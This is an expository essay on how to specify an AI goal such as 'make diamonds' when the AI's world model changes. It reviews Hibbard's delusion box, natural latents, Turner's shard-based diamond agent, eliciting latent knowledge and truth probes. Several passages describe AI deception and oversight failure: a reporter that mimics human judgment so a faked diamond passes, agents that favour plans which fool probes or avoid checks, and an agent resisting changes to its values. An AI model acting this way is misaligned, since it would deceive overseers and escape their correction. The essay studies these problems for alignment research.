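| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent has to discover these rules. Steps 1 and 4 look the same to it, but different readings follow them, so two variables can't explain the cycle. The agent can also overwrite both readings with values it chooses, and this ability serves as its delusion box. When it stops overwriting them, the readings usually resume the cycle at the right step, so something other than the readings must store the position in the cycle. Hibbard wrote a short program that tried 1,458 simple models, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He argues that the agent will very probably learn them if its training lasts long enough.

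At each step the agent also makes a guess. Its utility is 1 if the guess equals the variable it doesn't observe, and 0 otherwise. The programmer can describe the variable this way before the agent has learned anything, and in the learned model the description matches r.

The agent knows that r copies the previous value of s, so it guesses correctly every time as long as it leaves its readings alone. If it overwrites them for one step, it has to predict the value of s it missed, and its next guess is correct with probability 0.99. This probability falls to about 0.96 after 7 steps of overwriting, 0.72 after 70 and 0.51 after 350. Overwriting the readings therefore makes the agent's guesses less accurate, and it brings no benefit because the agent doesn't value the readings themselves.

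In Hibbard's second example, the goal concerns a variable that the agent does observe. The agent still learns to distinguish the variable from its reading, because the variable's value reappears when the agent stops overwriting the reading. The agent can expect a utility of 0.875 per step with accurate readings, but only 0.5 with the box permanently on.

Both agents avoid the box because they need information. Hibbard points out that an agent in a world without chance would stop valuing observations once it had learned the rules, although using the box would then no longer make its predictions less accurate. His proof also assumes the learned model stays fixed. Suppose the agent instead scored each possible future with the model that the percepts in that future would make most probable. It might then gain by arranging misleading percepts, such as a photograph that it would mistake for real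 diamonds under its later model.

A diamond maximizer built like Hibbard's agent relies only on its most probable model. Once that model is quantum physics, the agent ignores the one-in-a-trillion hypothesis that it lives in a simulation run by an atomic computer. If its description of diamond matches nothing in the quantum model, it fails or keeps looking, which is safer than acting on that hypothesis. But it also ignores hypotheses that deserve attention. In the earlier sealed vault example, the vault held 8 kg of diamond under one program with 1/9 of the weight. Hibbard's agent would ignore that program and treat the vault as certainly empty.

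### What the description assumes

Hibbard admits that a description may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. If the agent in his first example discovers that r is a combination of two hidden variables, the description "the variable that it doesn't observe" matches both, and the agent faces a small ontological crisis. The agent could also learn a false model by coincidence. For instance, the random reversals of s might occur mostly when the agent guesses 1, so that its guesses seem to influence s.

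The method therefore requires designers to know something about the environment. If they know it completely, as in chess, they can write the utility function directly, but Hibbard considers a model-based utility function impossible if they know nothing about it. He places the physical world in between, since designers know that it contains people, buildings and economies, and can describe them with text, pictures or measurements. He adds that total ignorance would be a problem for any utility function, because even an accurate reward signal for what the agent should be doing amounts to a great deal of knowledge.

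The paper assumes a matching algorithm exists and doesn't discuss how it would work. In the toy worlds, matching means finding the one hidden variable in a list of three. One of Hibbard's more realistic goals is to keep a man named John Smith healthy, which would require the agent to find both the man and his health in a model of the whole world. For diamond, this matching step is the ontology identification problem.

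### Hypotheses in a readable language

Matching is easy in Hibbard's examples partly because he restricts the models to dynamic Bayesian networks. Such a network specifies a set of variables and which of them directly influence each variable from one time step to the next, and with what probabilities. The agent can look for the cause of a picture by following the links backwards from the camera reading, whereas there is no general way to find it in an arbitrary program. Arbital discusses this kind of restriction for a diamond maximizer.

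Arbital suggests that a restricted language could still be general enough to contain an explanation for every computable sequence of percepts, without counting every program as an explanation. According to the same page, dynamic Bayesian networks should be able to represent any Turing machine with limited memory. For example, a network could represent a machine with 1,000 tape cells using one variable for each cell, one for the position of the head and one for the machine's internal state.

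The same generality leads to the main objection. If a network can represent a computer, the most probable network may be one that simulates a computer running some other model of the world. The network's variables would then be memory cells. Following the links back from a picture of a diamond would lead to cell 512 and the position of the head, and the diamond would again be hidden in an unreadable program.

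This happened to AIXI-atomic, whose readable format could not directly express quantum physics. A network can have a similar weakness. Hibbard notes that a network written out as a table expresses repetition inefficiently, because a million identical atoms need a million entries. A simulated computer might need fewer entries if it could predict what the camera will show without storing every atom. Hibbard mentions a programming language with fixed-size arrays as one alternative. Such a language can apply one rule to a million atoms, which makes the direct description much shorter.

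Yudkowsky hopes that in a rich enough causal language, the simplest good model of the world would already contain diamond as a category. He imagines it as category 803,844 in a list that programmers know how to read. The model would also need several levels of detail, since no real agent can represent an aeroplane atom by atom. It would represent wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. According to Arbital, there is no known theory of probability for such multi-level models, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

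### Describing diamond by its structure

Even in a readable model, the agent has to find the right category. Arbital's first suggestion is to describe diamond by its internal structure. A carbon atom would be a thing made of six small things of one kind near six of a second kind and six of a third. It would be part of a diamond if it shared some of the first kind with four other such atoms arranged around it in a tetrahedron. The small things are electrons, protons and neutrons, but the description doesn't name them, so the search could find carbon in a model that uses different labels.

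The description can easily be too strict or too loose. Arbital's pattern requires six neutrons, so it excludes about 1% of carbon atoms, mostly carbon-13. A looser description, "things that are bound to four similar things", also fits silicon, which forms the same kind of crystal. Silicon is more than a hundred times as common as carbon in the Earth's crust, so an agent with this description might prefer to make silicon crystals.

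The programmers also have to guess how the model will represent the parts. A quantum model may describe all the electrons with a single mathematical function, leaving no separate electrons to count. The search would then find no carbon, even though the model predicts the behaviour of diamonds perfectly.

### Describing diamond by what it causes

Another approach is to give the agent pictures of diamonds and define diamond as whatever causes the pictures. The programmers don't need to know what diamond is made of. A jeweller in 1800 could have supplied the examples, and an agent could still use them after discovering quantum physics.

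But a picture has many causes, including the stone, the lamp, the camera and the photographer. Using many cameras and adding pictures of other objects taken in the same way would rule out most of these, but it wouldn't rule out a glass imitation that fooled whoever labelled the pictures. If a few imitations are among the examples, "things that look like diamonds to this person" explains the labels better than "diamonds" does.

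The agent might also be able to change what the description refers to. If "diamond" means whatever causes the pictures in a certain folder, the agent could add pictures of coal. Arbital therefore suggests that the agent treat the category's boundaries as a fact about the past. For example, the description could refer only to pictures taken before the programmers switched the agent on.

When a description matches several things, Arbital recommends that the agent ask the programmers rather than pursue a weighted mixture of the matches. The agent could identify the programmers causally too, by looking for the agents that caused its code to exist.

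Both methods fail on Yudkowsky's example of a program that predicts percepts by simulating a civilization. A search by structure might find diamonds in that civilization's jewellery, which have nothing to do with the diamonds around the agent. A search by cause would lead to the civilization's decisions about what to predict. Such a program might be fairly short, since simple laws of physics could produce the civilization. A restricted language makes these hypotheses less likely to be selected, but a network that can represent a large computer can still represent such a program.

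### Distant simulators

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a related objection. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes how a very capable AI system elsewhere in the universe could interfere with a goal defined by the causes of an agent's observations, by simulating many copies of that agent with the same experiences. Suppose the agent expects a million such copies and considers itself equally likely to be any of them or the original. The agent then concludes that its pictures of diamonds almost certainly come from a simulator, which can choose what causes them.

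The attack requires no communication, because the harm comes from the local agent's own beliefs about what distant systems would do. The simulators would have a motive to attack if a little computing gave them influence over everything the local agent could later control. According to Arbital, the attack should work by default under three conditions.

- The agent reasons about its own place in the world and about what causes its percepts.
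- It believes that distant systems care about what happens in its part of the universe, and that they choose as though their decisions affected what it predicts about them.
- Its goal depends on its beliefs about the causes of its percepts.

Arbital recommends keeping most AI systems from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. It also suggests that some safeguard should depend directly on a percept, such as a switch that the programmers can press.

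Christiano is less worried. He thinks it is futile to try to stop a sophisticated system from considering scenarios that people can imagine, and he expects more straightforward strategies to work. An agent that kept predicting interference by simulators would keep being wrong, and should learn from its mistakes. He adds that AIXI's hypotheses include some fairly simple predictors that reject the simulation argument. If such a predictor is 30 bits longer than a rival that repeatedly assigns a probability of one half to interference that never happens, it has as much weight as the rival after 30 false alarms.

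Yudkowsky replies that the belief may not be an error. A superintelligence could simulate an early AI system using few of its resources, so the million copies might really exist, and a process that removes only false beliefs would leave this one in place. Christiano's argument also doesn't help against patient simulators, who could reproduce the ordinary world exactly until the agent made some crucial decision. The severity of the problem depends on how the agent assigns probabilities to being one of many copies, and Christiano hesitates to call any answer to that question true or false.

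### Natural latents

Descriptions by structure or cause require somebody to guess what a future model will contain. John Wentworth and David Lorell ask instead which concepts every good model must contain in some form. In *Natural Latents*, their two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables. Stated exactly, a variable Λ in Alice's model is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

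- **Mediation:** Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** Either set of observations is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The central theorem is that any variable M that meets the mediation condition determines every variable R that meets the redundancy condition. The proof for the exact case starts by fixing a value of M. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal R, so R is independent of itself, which is possible only if it has a single value. Each value of M therefore allows only one value of R.

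Bob's latent variables must also account for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob's variables determine it, however strange his model is. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each accounts for all of that dependence. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's variable must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

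A coin example shows how large the error can be when the conditions hold only approximately. Suppose somebody tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. On average, it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits.

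### Whether carbon meets the conditions

Alice and Bob can also stand for the same agent before and after a scientific discovery. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a scientist who works with natural latents can expect those concepts to survive in future theories. Whether carbon is such a concept depends on which observations X₁ and X₂ are.

Suppose a chemist cuts a lump of carbon in two and tests each half. Testing either half is enough to identify the element, so the element meets the redundancy condition. It doesn't meet the mediation condition, because the halves also share a temperature, impurities and a crystal form. Even if the chemist already knows that both halves are carbon, learning that one is diamond makes it much more likely that the other is too.

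The central theorem still helps, because it requires only that the old concept be redundant. If a quantum model describes the lump fully enough to account for everything the halves have in common, that description determines the element. In principle, the agent can find the element by predicting the result of the old chemical test with the quantum model. The same method works for "this lump is a diamond", since an X-ray of either half would reveal the crystal form. It works less well for a single bond near the surface, which leaves few traces elsewhere. Programmers might therefore do better to define the goal in terms of crystals than in terms of bond counts.

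This method identifies whatever would pass the old tests. A perfect imitation of diamond would pass them too, so the agent would count it as diamond even if the quantum model clearly represented the difference. Better tests would help, but the concept would still depend on observations.

A single atom can meet both conditions if X₁ and X₂ come from different times. Wentworth and Lorell consider systems in which one part of the state stays the same while the rest becomes thoroughly scrambled. The unchanged part is approximately a natural latent between the earlier and later states. For example, a carbon atom in a living body changes position, speed and bonds but keeps its six protons. In the atomic model, the variable corresponding to the number of protons is the atom's type. The two carry the same information if the instruments detect only chemical behaviour and we ignore the small chemical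 differences between isotopes.

The number of neutrons also stays the same. If the instruments can weigh single atoms, the nuclear model must include this number to explain why the earlier and later weights agree. But in the old theory every carbon atom weighs 12 units, so its predictions differ from the new theory's, and the theorem no longer applies. Natural latents therefore cover the routine part of the translation, where the theories agree, but don't settle whether carbon-14 is carbon.

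### Noise and small disagreements

Exact natural latents are rare. *two classical answers to what do two variables share* relates the two conditions to two older measures of what a pair of variables has in common. For most probability distributions these measures differ, so no variable meets both conditions exactly. The paper's July 2026 sequel, *approximate natural latents have exact prices*, notes that one per cent noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent.

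Suppose two cameras each report whether a stone is on the table. If they always agree, the stone's presence is an exact natural latent. If they disagree one time in a hundred, no informative variable can be determined with certainty from each report on its own. The first camera's report nearly meets this condition, because the second camera's report leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. The approximate theorem covers this case, so the rarity of exact natural latents is not a serious objection.

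A more damaging result is that agents whose predictions differ only slightly can have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes two agents predicting the behavior of a channel that carries a million-bit message. One is almost certain that the channel copies the message perfectly, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, so their predictions diverge by only about 50 bits in either direction. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the whole message, while the second agent's contains no information. Both latents meet the two conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

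In the earlier example of atomic and nuclear physics, 100 bits of evidence made the new theory as probable as the old one. That much evidence could therefore change which concepts are natural. One reader of the post argues that it should, because a single clever experiment can overturn how scientists divide up a subject. That may be right for beliefs, but it does little to reassure a programmer who has tied a goal to the old concept.

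The post offers a partial solution in which an agent can construct a latent variable by redrawing each part of the data at random from its distribution given the other parts. In the channel example, the two agents' variables still differ by about a million bits in content, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the data. A later addition proves a general bound of this kind, though the bound weakens as the number of variables grows.

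### Natural latents for programs

The version closest to AIXI replaces probabilities with program lengths. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* imagines a customer and a bartender who both predict by Solomonoff's method. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The customer gets the right drink only if both sort the drinks into the same categories, although neither can inspect the other's programs.

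In this version, a natural latent is a string that can serve as the shared part of a nearly shortest description of the data. It contains everything two or more items have in common and nothing that is missing from any of them. If the customer and the bartender each find such a string, a short program can compute either string from the other. The proof assumes that both people have seen the same items and use the same universal machine. These assumptions are natural for one agent comparing its old theory with its new one.

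A commenter on *natural latents the concepts* worries that the approach is circular because it starts from the idea that dogs are things and works backwards. The bar example partly answers this by deriving the categories from the data, grouping items by whether they share information. But this rule would put carbon and silicon together, since both form four bonds and the same kind of crystal. To separate them, the agent must already treat what they share as background knowledge. The post accepts that real categories depend on such knowledge and conjectures that natural latents organize most of it too.

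*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes the two conditions as a low-level tool and says everyday concepts will probably need more complicated structures built from them. A reader who studied the theory for *A Test Suite for Concepts* complains that few concrete examples have been worked out precisely. The theorem above also requires each set of observations to determine the latent variable, at least approximately. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that such a latent variable exists whenever a looser, more random version does, but they later found a fatal flaw in it.

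It is also hard for the diamond maximizer to extend the concept of diamond from stones it can examine to stones it can't, such as those in the sealed vault. The agent could learn which variables in its model represent diamond on the tray, then look for the same kind of variables in its model of the vault. This works if the model represents both places in the same way. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* began with a similar puzzle, about what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. It proves that if a variable remains a natural latent when the proportions of a mixture of cases change, it is a natural latent in each case. But applying the theorem still requires observations in each case, and the agent has none from the vault.

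## How much of the argument applies to trained AI systems

Engineers build AI systems by training neural networks, not by writing down AIXI's formula. A neural network is a program containing up to billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes the weights in small steps until the network does well on examples or earns high rewards. Such a system has limited computing power, and its designers write neither a utility function nor a class of hypotheses for it. The argument against stating a goal in terms of atoms assumed unlimited computing power, a written utility function and a written class of hypotheses, and dropping each assumption affects the argument differently.

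### Limited computing power

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year, counting better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms. But AIXI-tl's computing time doubles with each extra bit of program length, so a tenfold increase allows programs to be only 3.3 bits longer. At that rate, moving from 20-bit programs to 120-bit ones would take 30 years. Real systems will still have to limit their computation, including in how they represent the world.

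A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, far too many to list in AIXI-atomic's format. A realistic agent would need a multi-level model that represents wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. It would know that wings consist of atoms but would rarely use that fact in its calculations.

A utility function then has to work across the levels. The agent might store a stone as "one gram of diamond" at one level and as a partial list of atoms at another, and adding both entries would count the stone twice. Using only the upper level causes a different problem. Suppose a microscope would reveal that 5 per cent of the stone is graphite. If the function scores the agent's final model, the agent gets 0.95 if it examines the stone and 1 if it doesn't, so it does better by not examining it. Yudkowsky thinks that a theory of reasoning with multi-level models would be a good first step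 towards a goal that can adapt when the levels change.

The problem also arises earlier for an agent with limited computing power. AIXI weights programs by length, regardless of speed, so only new evidence changes its favoured description of diamond. A limited agent gains from any description that saves time or memory, such as storing a crystal as one repeated cell. For this reason, Yudkowsky expects the agent's representation of diamond to change long before its theory of physics does.

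These early changes should be easier to handle than a change of physics. The old and new descriptions make nearly the same predictions, so natural latents carry over between them, and programmers could check one description against the other. This check is difficult for a trained network, because each training step can change billions of weights without identifying which concepts have changed.

The part of the argument about an agent pursuing diamonds in an outer universe depends on exact arithmetic, so it doesn't apply to trained networks, which usually calculate with only a few significant digits. If such a network's goal stopped matching anything, the network would probably follow whatever habits its training had left, and the theory doesn't predict what those would be.

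### No written goal and no chosen class of hypotheses

The argument's premise that the utility function takes atomic states as input does not hold as stated for a network trained with rewards, because the programmer never writes a rule for counting carbon atoms. The network's behaviour may still come to depend in a similar way on an internal feature that responds to diamond. Further training can change what that feature responds to or how the rest of the network uses it.

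Trained systems also differ from AIXI-atomic in the hypotheses they can consider. AIXI-atomic ended up with an absurd theory because its programmers had excluded the true physics. A language model, a network trained to predict text, has processed textbooks on quantum mechanics before anyone gives it a task. The change from atoms to quantum fields is therefore unlikely to disrupt a goal it acquires afterwards, though a later theory still might.

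One participant in the debate about diamond maximizers doubts that the problem is hard for any AI system that includes a language model, because such a model can already describe diamond's crystal structure, hardness and optical properties. The participant makes an exception for getting the system to adopt the intended goal. That exception is large, since a network can define diamond correctly in its output without having diamond as its goal. Its internal states are also long lists of unlabeled numbers, so a programmer who wants to attach a goal to its concept of diamond still doesn't know which numbers represent that concept.

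### Training an agent to value diamond

Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) argues that training might make definitions unnecessary. It describes how ordinary methods could produce an agent that makes a lot of diamond. Turner presents this as a plausible story with invented details, meant to test whether designers can instil any chosen goal. The agent ends up killing everyone, which counts as a success in this test because only the diamonds matter.

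The network first learns to predict a large and varied collection of data in which diamonds are unusually common. Turner expects it to form a concept of diamond because the concept helps with prediction. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Next, the trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects. Among the simple concepts the network already has, "diamond" should best predict the reward. Later tasks include chess games and difficult mazes, always with a diamond at the end.

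Each reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Turner calls the resulting influences on behaviour "shards", and expects the diamond shard to become the strongest because every reward involves a diamond. The trainers also reward the agent for gambling on a 50 per cent chance of five diamonds and penalize it for taking two for certain, which teaches it to care about the average number of diamonds. Eventually the agent understands its own training. If diamonds still dominate its decisions by then, it will resist changes to its values that would lead to fewer diamonds.

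Nobody in this story specifies how pure a diamond must be or which atoms count, because the agent steers towards typical diamonds as its own concept represents them. Turner isn't trying to build a pure maximizer and thinks one would be extremely hard to get. The post lists changes of ontology among its open questions. For example, an agent that values being near diamonds may at first believe that it is a robot and later learn that it is a program running across a server farm. It's then unclear where the agent would have to be to count as near a diamond.

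Nate Soares doubts nearly every stage of the plan. He thinks an agent that trains only on reaching diamonds won't learn to think, and that harder tasks will also reward internal goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He also thinks the rewards will strengthen attractions to glittering things, or to stones cut in a certain style. He expects these extra goals and attractions to ruin the plan once the agent starts to reflect on its values and reconcile them.

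Human values show why the result is hard to predict. Soares suggests that most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but that some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this conflict might start to care more about distant victims, or decide that they had cared too much about nearby ones. People don't always side with their stronger feeling, either. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet decide on reflection that the unease was right.

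Turner answered that an agent with a strong diamond shard would reject any plan to adopt values that produce no diamonds, since the shard helps evaluate the plan. An agent with several values might divide its resources among them, using some comets to make diamonds and others to make staples. Turner thinks a value's strength during training is a good guide to what remains after reflection, at least if the agent already cares about diamonds when it reflects. Soares thinks the result depends on how the agent happens to settle its internal conflicts. One reader suggested a mechanism that would support Soares's view. If only certain parts of the agent do the reflecting, then values closely tied to those parts, such as doing science or gaining power, may shape the outcome more than a strong urge does.

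Soares and Turner also disagree about the purpose of the exercise. Soares wants to learn how to aim an agent reliably at one simple target, so he would learn little from an agent that makes some diamond along with many other things. Turner thinks that target is a badly chosen problem.

Turner's argument about self-protection is persuasive only if the agent's concept of diamond already identifies diamond correctly. An agent whose concept included glass imitations would protect that concept just as carefully. The argument is also little help in an ontological crisis, where the agent would have to judge each new definition of diamond by a concept that no longer clearly applies.

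Another reader objects that large networks are roughly Bayesian learners, which generalize well because training strengthens every rule that fits the data rather than just one. Training would then strengthen both "approach diamonds" and "approach whatever the trainers reward", but Turner's story needs an early diamond shard to crowd out such rivals. The reader suspects that early training matters less in larger networks, but is very uncertain about this.

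### Eliciting latent knowledge

A mistaken label favours the second of those rules, as the glass imitations did when pictures defined diamond. Christiano, Cotra and Xu studied the same difficulty in a network that people want to question, in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine the SmartVault, an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, takes a video of the vault and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out the actions whose predicted video people rate most highly.

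Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent this swap in its internal states. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads those states and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answers.

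Two very different reporters could pass this training.

- **Direct translator:** It converts the predictor's internal states into human concepts. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points where the diamond is and checks whether they lie inside the vault.
- **Human simulator:** It works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

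On simple scenes, the translator and the simulator give the same answers. If somebody replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is there. Errors in the training data favor the simulator. If people mislabel 3 of 10,000 scenes, the simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the translator matches only 9,997.

Christiano and colleagues tried to rule out the simulator by adding penalties, and found a counterexample each time. A penalty on complexity can fail as the predictor improves. The translator may start out simpler, because it only needs to define a few concepts, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the simulator stays the same size when the predictor improves, and the translator may have to grow. If the predictor moves from solid objects to molecules, then atoms, then fields,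 each step can make the translation longer, until the simulator is simpler.

Another proposal was to penalize reporters that use the later stages of the predictor's calculation. The predictor has to compute whether a thief takes the diamond before it can compute every detail of the video, so a translator can stop early. The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. The predictor can then compute that people will see nothing wrong before it computes whether the theft happens, and a bad reporter can stop at that point.

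*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem as closely related to ontology identification. Christiano and colleagues suggest that truthful answers from the reporter, even to very narrow questions, may be enough to define an acceptable utility function. A diamond maximizer could then ask the reporter about the sealed vault instead of reading pixels. They think a deep change in physics is unlikely to cause trouble, and worry more about "messy" mismatches, in which a network reasons in ways that have no short explanation in human terms.

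In 2021, researchers at the center hoped for significant progress within a year. Their follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, uses the same example of a diamond watched by cameras and looks for a way to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that someone will make it appear to stay.

### Translating between human and network concepts

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from the mistakes people make when they rate an AI system. Their theory describes a course of events ξ by the strength λ(ξ) of each feature ω that a person cares about. The person sees only an observation o and believes that the features have strengths ε(o). If R(ω) is how much the person values each feature, the true value of the events and the person's rating are

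$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda(\xi)(\omega)\,R(\omega), \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon(o)(\omega)\,R(\omega)$$

Trainers who know what the person believed can work out R from the ratings and then apply it to what really happened. Take a vault with two features, diamond and tampering:

| Scene | True strengths (diamond, tampering) | Believed strengths | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on its pedestal | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 10 |
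| Crude photograph | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −5 |
| Perfect photograph | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 10 |

Training directly on the ratings would teach the system that a perfect photograph is worth 10. Using the believed strengths, the system can instead infer from the first two rows that diamond is worth 10 and tampering −5, so the perfect photograph is really worth −5. If nobody had rated the crude photograph, tampering could have any value, including a positive one. Lang and Forré call a model of the person's beliefs complete if the ratings leave no such ambiguity about G. A model is complete if the true strengths in every possible course of events are a weighted sum of the strengths the person believes in for some observations. People may therefore misjudge many scenes, as long as they sometimes recognize each kind of problem.

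Trainers don't normally have a list of a person's features and beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that they can use a substitute, such as the numbers inside a neural network. Let λ̂ and ε̂ be the network's counterparts of λ and ε. A sufficient condition for the substitute to be able to represent both the person's values and their ratings is that some linear map Ψ satisfies

$$\Psi\,\hat\lambda(\xi) = \lambda(\xi), \qquad \Psi\,\hat\epsilon(o) = \epsilon(o)$$

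for every course of events and every observation. Linear means that each human feature is a weighted sum of the network's numbers, with the same weights in all cases. Nobody has to find Ψ, which only has to exist. If the substitute is also complete, any weighting of its numbers that reproduces the ratings gives the correct G. The trainers can fit the weighting to ε̂ and then use it on λ̂.

The second equation is harder to satisfy because the network has to represent the person's mistakes in the same format as the facts. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. They suggest showing the network only what the person saw, instructing it to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. Completeness can also require many ratings. If a network's internal states vary in 5,000 independent ways, guaranteeing completeness without other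 knowledge of the person's values takes ratings of at least 5,000 suitably different observations. The theorems also require exact equality, and Lang and Forré leave an approximate version to future work.

For the diamond goal, this replaces de Blanc's map with a fixed set of ratings. When the network changes, the trainers can fit new weights to the old ratings, as long as a suitable Ψ exists for the new network. But if the new network distinguishes carbon-12 from carbon-14 and no rating reflects the difference, the value of carbon-14 is ambiguous again.

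### Looking for truth inside language models

Researchers can test whether a network represents a concept in this linear form. They record the network's internal numbers while it processes many examples, then fit a weighted sum, called a linear probe, that separates the examples with the concept from those without it. Much of this work concerns truth, the concept an honest reporter would need.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes transfer between five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They also tested the probes on existing honesty benchmarks and on two types of lying, including sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The probes worked well across most of these domains but failed on both types of lying.

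That failure matters for eliciting latent knowledge because, in sycophancy, the truth differs from what a person would like to believe. A probe that works on ordinary statements may be least reliable in these cases, where a reporter has to be a translator and not a simulator.

Each probe defines a direction in the network's activation space. Ying and colleagues found that the similarity of two probes' directions, adjusted for how the activations vary together, almost perfectly predicts how well the probes transfer between domains (R² = 0.98). They conclude that networks contain several truth directions, some general and some specific to one domain. They also found that post-training, the later stage that turns a network into a chat assistant, moved sycophantic lying further from the other types of lying. The representation changed without any new discovery about truth, much as Yudkowsky expects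 for diamond. A goal attached to the old direction might have needed refitting.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how far such probes transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes on seven datasets and found that those fitted on one task generally failed on others unless the tasks were similar. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes fitted on simple statements generalized well to question answering, and that more capable models represented truth more consistently when a statement was negated. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites later evaluations in which transfer was weak and probes were sensitive to typos and rewording. A mixture of general and task-specific directions could explain the conflict, since transfer would then depend on which tasks the researchers compared.

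Even a very accurate probe would be risky as a goal. Suppose that a probe for "the diamond is in the vault" is wrong about one plan in a thousand. An agent that considers a million plans will find about a thousand that mislead the probe. If fooling the probe takes less effort than guarding the diamond, an agent that seeks the highest reading for the least effort will favour those plans. A low average error rate on a test set gives little protection against this kind of search.

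### Whether different networks represent matter alike

If different networks represented carbon in the same way, a goal attached to one network's concept of carbon would be easier to transfer to another. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 networks, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of characters and others as the positions of its atoms in space. The researchers gave the networks the same structures, recorded the numbers in each network's last hidden layer, and measured how similarly the networks arranged the structures.

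The arrangements were similar even between networks that took different kinds of input. Among the networks that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones were more similar to the best one. This is encouraging for the diamond goal because it suggests that better models of matter tend towards a common form.

The result changed when networks trained mainly on materials received molecules unlike those in their training data. Nearly all of them produced representations that contained little information. These representations were even more alike than before on a measure of overall arrangement, because the networks had lost much the same distinctions. Agreement between networks is therefore weak evidence that they have the right concept. A diamond maximizer would probably look for new ways to arrange carbon, and in those cases its representation might stop separating diamond from everything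 else.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. Wider networks, which have more internal numbers per layer, score higher on many similarity measures even if the networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also score higher when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, as they often do. Gröger and colleagues estimated these effects by shuffling the data so that items in one network no longer corresponded to items in the other, then measuring the remaining similarity.

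After this correction, most of the apparent overall convergence between networks disappeared. The networks still matched significantly in which items were close neighbours, even across different kinds of data, but not in the distances between them. Few neighbours match by chance: if each of 1,001 items has 10 nearest neighbours, two unrelated networks share only 1 per cent of them on average. Edamadaka and colleagues' main measure is also sensitive to neighbours, so the correction may affect it less than their measure of overall arrangement.

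Agreement about neighbours is still not enough to define a utility function. Two networks could both place diamond close to silicon and graphite but differ on what counts as diamond. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that similar internal structures in different models don't establish what those structures represent. Philosophers call one form of this difficulty the disjunction problem. If a feature responds to diamonds and to good glass imitations, it could represent diamond, with occasional errors, or it could correctly represent "diamond or glass". Finding the same feature in two networks doesn't show which reading is right.

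The paper suggests studying representations more actively, through the tasks in which a system uses them. Turner's plan to put out sapphires and shiny white objects is a simple test of this kind, but it can only separate diamond from the imitations the trainers think to include.
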